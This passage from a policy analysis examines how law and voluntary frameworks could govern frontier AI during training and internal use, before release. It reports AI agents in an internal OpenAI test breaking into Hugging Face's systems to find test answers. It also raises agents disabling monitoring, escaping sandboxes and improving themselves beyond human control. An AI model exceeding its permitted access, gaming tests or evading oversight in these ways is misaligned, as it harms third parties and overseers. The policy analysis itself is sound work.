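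NIST added a Generative AI Profile in July 2024, with more than 200 suggested actions for 12 kinds of risk. Several of these actions address the gaps in the frontier laws. The profile suggests that a company planning a highly capable model write a plan for testing its weapons and hacking abilities before development starts. It also recommends that policies on collecting and keeping data take account of dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company following this advice would have to think about the virology archive before pretraining Heron, which no American frontier law requires.

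But the advice lets companies decide how much risk to accept. The profile tells them to set minimum thresholds for approving a deployment but doesn't supply them. The 2023 framework states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Heron's maker could write a data policy that mentions pathogen protocols and then decide to keep all the protocols in its data.

Companies can be certified as meeting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, staff roles, risk assessments and internal audits a company uses to control its AI work. Its annex lists controls for the source, quality and preparation of data, and for testing, deployment and monitoring after deployment. A company must consider each control but can leave one out if it explains why. An outside certification body checks the system and audits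 it regularly afterwards. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

The standard requires a company to run a sound process but doesn't limit what a model may be able to do. Suppose two developers find that their models can explain how to make a nerve agent. One has a rule against releasing any model that gives a complete method, while the other accepts the danger if a filter blocks 90 percent of requests. Both could be certified if they assess the risk, record the decision, have the right manager sign it and review it every year.

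The standard is meant to suit hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories. A single test for all of them would be useless, so the lack of one isn't a defect. A sound process also makes it harder for a company to lose track of a decision, such as who agreed to keep the virology archive. But people could easily take a certificate as evidence that the model is safe.

The company also chooses the scope of its management system, so it could get a certificate for the service it sells to customers and leave out the research model its own staff use. A buyer would have to read the scope on the certificate to notice.

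### When a voluntary standard gains legal weight

In Europe, a standard carries the most weight when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't get this status automatically. The Commission's request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, made in 2023 and revised in 2025, was for standards on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and didn't include general-purpose models like Heron. The Act lets providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is available, so the Code of Practice has served many of the purposes that a standard would.

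American laws use standards in weaker ways. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates standards and to follow what it writes. If Heron's maker promised in its framework to carry out every relevant action in NIST's profile, it would have to adopt a data policy that considers weapons information. California could penalise it for failing to do so, even though SB 53 has no rules on choosing data. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to write only that NIST's work "informs" its approach, which promises much less.

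Texas's AI law, in force since January 1, 2026, gives companies a reason to adopt a standard. A company that substantially follows NIST's profile or a similar framework can have a defence if its own internal review finds a violation. But the law mainly bans AI built for purposes such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging self-harm, so the defence has little to do with whether Heron might escape its sandbox. Customers can also write standards into contracts, though this does little for a model the company doesn't sell.

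### The Seoul commitments

Company pledges covered the early stages of development before most of the current laws did. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to assess risks across a model's lifecycle, including before deployment "and, as appropriate, before and during training". The words "as appropriate" let each company decide whether to assess risks before or during training, but the promise to assess them before deployment is unqualified.

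The companies also promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Taken literally, this promise restricts pretraining more than any duty in American law does. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, and Anthropic has since made its promise to pause depend partly on what its competitors do.

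Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the pledge set no penalty for missing the deadline. METR's December 2025 comparison found twelve companies with published frameworks, which would leave at least eight of the twenty signatories without one.

CSIS ranks the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine laws and frameworks it compared, and suggests this is probably because they were negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The commitments still had some effect on later law. They asked companies to publish a safety framework voluntarily, and that framework is now the central document in California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. Voluntary commitments can therefore lead to legal requirements, even if some companies ignore them at first.

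### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Despite its name, the accord concerns ordinary frontier models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that an order issued that day replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

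The accord has four layers. The first is a set of internal controls for tracking what models can do and how well aligned they are "during training and deployment", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. These controls cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment, and the fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from everyone involved.

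The accord mentions training, which the state laws mostly leave to a company's own framework. It doesn't mention the choice of training data or limit what a company may train.

It is less clear how the promises apply to internal deployment. Suppose Heron's training ends on March 1, staff start using it the next day, and customers get it on May 1. The promise to monitor Heron's capabilities and alignment covers those two months if "deployment" includes use by staff, but doesn't clearly cover them if it means release, as it does in the state laws. The promise about hacking isn't tied to a stage, so the company would still have to stop Heron from breaking into another firm's computers in April. That promise also fits the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation of an unreleased model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects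 the wording to a run of such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The September text gave no dates. By December 4, the companies had agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
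| December 31, 2026 | Announce how it will put its internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance |

An auditor hired on the last day of December could start work a month before the company must have any minimum standards to check. This may be useful, because an outsider could point out weaknesses in the standards while the company is still writing them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline it does have and still have no completed audit at the end of 2027.

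Under the accord, the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". If Heron's maker intended only to review the logs once a month, an auditor could confirm that staff did so, even if Heron could do serious damage in an afternoon. The auditor's role in the deadline statement, to "monitor model safety", sounds broader, and a company could choose to give its auditor that role. That would be an improvement, because an auditor who checks only whether controls operate as intended can't object to one that works as designed but is too weak.

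*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the recommendations, and that their existing controls don't always work. Outside audits and independent board oversight could still help companies that didn't have them. The board committee has an advantage at the early stages because it can ask about a training run or an internal model that regulators don't know about. But its members owe duties to the company's owners and might hesitate to stop a profitable project.

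### What happens if a signatory doesn't comply?

The accord provides no penalty for breaking it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. This is partly true, since few officials have the expertise to audit a frontier developer. But the accord relies on outside auditors to do much the same work, and a government could hire such auditors or give them legal powers.

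The task force can at least ask questions. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). A company might not want to explain a missed deadline to such senior officials, especially after the government interrupted Anthropic's sales in June. But that pressure depends on who holds office and how much they care about audits, and outsiders can't predict how they would use it.

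Other laws may apply if a company lies about what it has done. If Heron's maker said an auditor had approved its controls when it had never hired one, California could argue that this broke SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The company would probably break no law by missing the deadline and admitting it. A company could make the pledge enforceable by copying it into its SB 53 framework, but it has little reason to take on that liability.

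Congress could give the accord legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's statement that codifying the steps "may make sense" over time. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress remains deadlocked. If nothing changes before 2028, Illinois's audit requirement will bind large developers there whether or not they signed the accord.

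## Should the law reach further back than release?

There is a good case for requiring companies to watch for dangerous behaviour during training and testing, and to report serious incidents before release. The case is weaker for dictating how they train a model or requiring permission for each training run. Most current AI policy concentrates on later stages, and this is true well beyond the frontier laws.

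### Where AI policy documents mention risk

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, used large language models to classify the documents in AGORA by which of six stages each one covers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development defined the stages: plan and design, collect and process data, build and use the model, verify and validate, deploy, and operate and monitor. The documents mention risks most often at the last two stages, and less often at data collection. The researchers call this a "post-hoc framing" and recommend more attention to risk during data collection.

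The count is large but crude. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs AGORA, worked with MIT on a pilot covering more than 950 documents, and CSET's April 2026 update put the total at over 1,000. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five language models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which reuses the data, says that a document gets one to three points on each topic and that good coverage requires clear, specific references and several sentences of description.

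A document can therefore score well on a stage without requiring anyone to do anything at that stage. AGORA also includes proposed laws, so a failed bill counts as a document just as the EU AI Act does. Most importantly, the archive covers AI in general, including hiring software. If a hiring tool rejects good applicants because of biased data, the harm happens when an employer uses it, so a law would naturally discuss the risk at that stage. The count supports the claim that policy documents neglect data collection, but it can't show that this is a mistake. It also has little bearing on internal deployment, because the six stages don't separate a company's own use of a model from its release.

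### Why rules begin at release

Product-safety law, on which the EU AI Act draws, usually applies when a company supplies its product, because that is when people outside the company can get hurt. A toy maker can build dangerous prototypes as long as they stay in the workshop. Release is also public, so officials can learn of it from the news.

Work before release is secret and doesn't divide clearly into separate events. Suppose engineers stop Heron's pretraining on day 40, change the mixture of data and restart from a copy saved on day 35. A law that required a filing before each training run would have to settle whether this was one run or two. Engineers might skip useful corrections to avoid a second filing if it counted as two, but if it counted as one, a company could change almost everything about a model under its original filing.

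But some laws apply before a product is sold. A drug company generally needs a regulator's permission before it tests a new drug on people, and a nuclear operator needs a licence before it starts a reactor, because these activities can themselves hurt people. Much of the dispute over frontier AI is about whether developing a model is more like designing a toy or running a reactor. The toy comparison became harder to defend in July 2026, when agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face.

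### What earlier duties could prevent

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. The Hugging Face break-in did limited damage and OpenAI has since improved its monitoring, which could be reasons not to extend the law. But the damage was limited partly because the agents were looking for the answers to a test, and a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped agents that were looking for something more valuable.

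Another reason to start early is that companies use their internal models to build the next ones. Stix and colleagues expect the world's most advanced systems to work first inside the companies that develop them. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were already using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". Burnham read out parts of the letter at a parliamentary hearing, and the MP Liam Byrne published the transcript (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute believes that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remains "highly uncertain".

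Delays in telling officials matter more when AI speeds up research. Suppose staff use Heron for two months before its release, and officials only learn what it can do at release. If Heron doubles the speed of the company's research, the company makes as much progress in those two months as it used to make in four. If Heron makes research five times as fast, the company makes ten months' worth. Companies can fairly argue against slowing the research, since faster research isn't harmful in itself and may produce better safety methods, but that argument doesn't justify keeping officials uninformed.

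Some early decisions are also expensive to reverse. If Heron's maker discovers after pretraining that the data contained pathogen protocols, retraining from scratch would take another 100 days and cost about $80 million. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering the data added less than 1 percent to the training compute, which would be under $0.8 million for Heron. On cost alone, filtering would be worth it if the company saw more than a 1 percent chance of having to retrain.

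The cost of retraining would give the company a reason to filter without a law only if someone could make it start again. If nobody can, its cheapest course is to keep the model and block dangerous questions, but that stops working if someone steals the weights.

### The objections to starting earlier

Earlier duties would cost money and slow research. OpenAI has said that its stricter safeguards for training and evaluation caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company's monitoring uses about a fifth as much compute as the activity it monitors. Heron's reinforcement learning costs roughly $40 million, so monitoring all of it at that ratio would add about $8 million, or 1.6 percent of the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold.

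A large developer can afford this, but a start-up might not be able to. The simplest answer is to keep exempting small companies but base the threshold partly on spending, so that a rich laboratory with no products is still covered.

Companies also worry that each office that receives their plans for a new model, which are very valuable to rivals, adds to the risk of theft. Officials could reduce this risk by reading documents and testing models on the company's premises. But secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to check the officials' work. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

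The tests are another weak point, especially for partly trained models. The AI Security Institute writes that progress has outpaced several risk-management practices. If a law stopped training whenever a test predicted danger, it would sometimes stop harmless models and let dangerous ones continue. A duty based on what a model has already done is easier to apply, because good logs can usually show, for example, whether an agent used a password that nobody gave it.

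Rules written now may also be out of date in a year. Singer and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. They favour laws such as SB 53, which generate evidence for later decisions. This is sensible, but SB 53 generates much less usable evidence about internal use than about release, which weakens the case for waiting to regulate internal use.

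The AI Security Institute prefers to develop good practice with companies first, which could later inform formal standards. It says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. This approach lets engineers correct a bad idea quickly, but a company can ignore the resulting practices. A legislature could keep some of this flexibility by writing an aim into law, such as detecting break-ins during training, and letting an agency update the methods.

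Finally, opponents can argue that general law already covers harm to outsiders. If a company's model breaks into someone's computers, the victim may be able to sue even if the model hasn't been released. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI under laws that aren't specific to AI. The risk of being sued gives companies a reason to be careful but leaves them to decide how to do their work.

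General law is a useful addition to duties that apply earlier in development, but it is a poor substitute for them. Liability works best when the victim knows who caused the harm and the company can pay for it. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible when it discovered the intrusion, and the attorney general sued four months later. Damages could not repair a disaster that killed thousands of people, and a company might go bankrupt before paying for one that cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

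### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

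OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in, and the word "could" might also cover failed attempts, which would give officials an earlier warning. But the definition wouldn't cover an agent that switched off OpenAI's own monitoring, because that monitoring doesn't belong to a third party. An agent that took over a stranger's website without reading anything private might not count either. The request also leaves out the choice of training data.

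Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, chief executive of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer competitors, though he accepted the safeguards may also be necessary. In 2025, OpenAI itself had warned California's governor that early-stage companies often can't absorb the costs of regulation. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

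These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show that the amendment would be bad. The moat argument is also weak as long as most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who criticised OpenAI's account of its past support for the law, still welcomed the request. He said that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to policymakers, and that it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI. A better criticism is that OpenAI asked for a duty it was already close to meeting, and left out the incidents inside its own systems that outsiders are least likely to discover.

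OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, when it was unclear whether legislators had time to act. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, also wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development. He expected an opportunity for that in early 2027, when the new Congress arrives.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's proposal covers more companies and gives the government more power. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends that the law cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A laboratory with no customers could therefore be covered because of its research spending. These developers would have to secure their whole development environment, including the computers used for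 training, and publish a risk report at least every six months.

The reports would cover every model the company offers to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" models it uses internally. The public would learn more about internal use than it does under SB 53. But a model's whole period of internal use could fall between two six-monthly reports, as it can between California's quarterly summaries. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may need to report more often if progress accelerates.

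An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, question the company and publish a review, including an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. This partly answers Byrne's complaint, but the evaluator still couldn't reveal the confidential material, so readers would have to rely on the evaluator's judgement about what was missing.

The framework would also close one gap in the state laws by requiring companies to report the theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. But its wording on deception is almost the same as SB 53's, including the condition that the behaviour must show "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in happened a month after Anthropic published the framework, and under its rules would probably have raised the same doubts about reporting as it did in California.

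Anthropic's framework offers several options for blocking dangerous models. An agency could act if an evaluator found that a company's models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the company hadn't completed the required evaluation. It could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One way to restrain the agency would be to make it go to court first. It isn't clear whether "deployed" here includes internal use. Elsewhere the framework refers to models that a company "deploys internally", which suggests it does, but a legislature would need to settle the point before relying on the term.

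The framework is a company's policy proposal, not a bill. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios judged that its ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

### The bill in Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would reach furthest back into development. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme, and a company would count as a developer once it takes "steps to initiate a training run". Officials could demand the training data as well as the weights, so they could examine Heron's virology archive itself rather than a summary.

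Kwon and Casper found that the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying doesn't cover internal use. But the duty to take part doesn't depend on deployment, so a company that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day even if it never released anything. Over a year, that comes to at least $365 million, a thousand times New York's penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement.

The bill sets no standard that a model must meet. The department would test Heron and give its maker a report on the risks. The company could then release the model even if the results were alarming. The tests are meant to inform Congress, which would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which is a reasonable protection against outdated rules.

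The power to collect weights is a greater worry. A government copy of every frontier model would be a major target for foreign spies, so the department would do better to run its tests on the company's computers where it can. The bill also doesn't require companies to announce their training runs, so officials might not know when to ask.

The Senate referred the bill to a committee on September 29, 2025, the day its sponsors introduced it. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no later action. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

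### The British proposals

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. On November 18, 2026, a House of Commons committee that Byrne chairs published a report listing ten gaps in the country's arrangements (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026)). One is "insufficient controls on internal pre-release deployment, training and containment". Others include no legal right for officials to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to stop a deployment. The AI Security Institute can test models only if companies cooperate.

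The committee's suggestions include a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This duty wouldn't need a trigger such as release, so it could apply to an accident on day 20 of pretraining as easily as to one a year after launch. It would also let companies choose their own methods, which would make the rules less likely to become outdated. But a company might not know what the duty required until a court had ruled on an accident. Regulators could publish guidance to make it clearer.

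A second committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already called for legislation in September. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, calls for protections covering AI's "entire" supply chain and lifecycle, and a single regulator to enforce them.

British law may have only a limited effect on the early stages, however. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most frontier models. Parliament could make the right to sell Heron in Britain depend on how its maker trained it, but that would give officials little control over a research model that the company never sells.

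At the hearing on November 30, Burnham set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which would let them see training and internal use as they happen. The principles are not yet legal duties, and he presented them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

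| Proposal | Earliest stage covered | Main mechanism | Enforcer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request | Training | Monitoring for break-ins and stronger cybersecurity | California's attorney general | Proposed amendment to SB 53 |
| Anthropic's framework | Training, for security | Risk reports, outside evaluators and power to block deployment | A government agency, perhaps through the courts | Company proposal |
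| Federal bill | Start of a training run | Compulsory testing, with data and weights on request | Department of Energy | Referred to a Senate committee |
| Commons committee's report | Training | Controls on training and internal use, and a duty to prevent harm | Government, accountable to Parliament | Recommendations to the government |

### Could a law ban self-improving AI?

The strictest option is to prohibit some kinds of development. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a debate on whether to put the most dangerous capabilities "off-limits". The federal bill would have the Department of Energy prepare options for preventing artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. It defines superintelligence partly by an AI's capacity to modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

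A ban on self-improving AI would need a workable definition. In its letter to Burnham, the AI Security Institute describes recursive self-improvement as AI building more capable AI "without any human involvement". Under that definition, Heron's maker could let Heron design, train and test its successor and avoid the ban by having one engineer approve the result each evening. A broader ban on any use of AI to improve AI would outlaw the coding assistants that developers already rely on.

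A law between these extremes could require companies to have a qualified person review each change a model makes to its successor's training. But a reviewer with 2,000 changes to check in an eight-hour shift would have less than 15 seconds for each, so the law would also have to specify what counts as a review. To enforce any of these versions, officials would need to know which models a company uses internally and what work it gives them.
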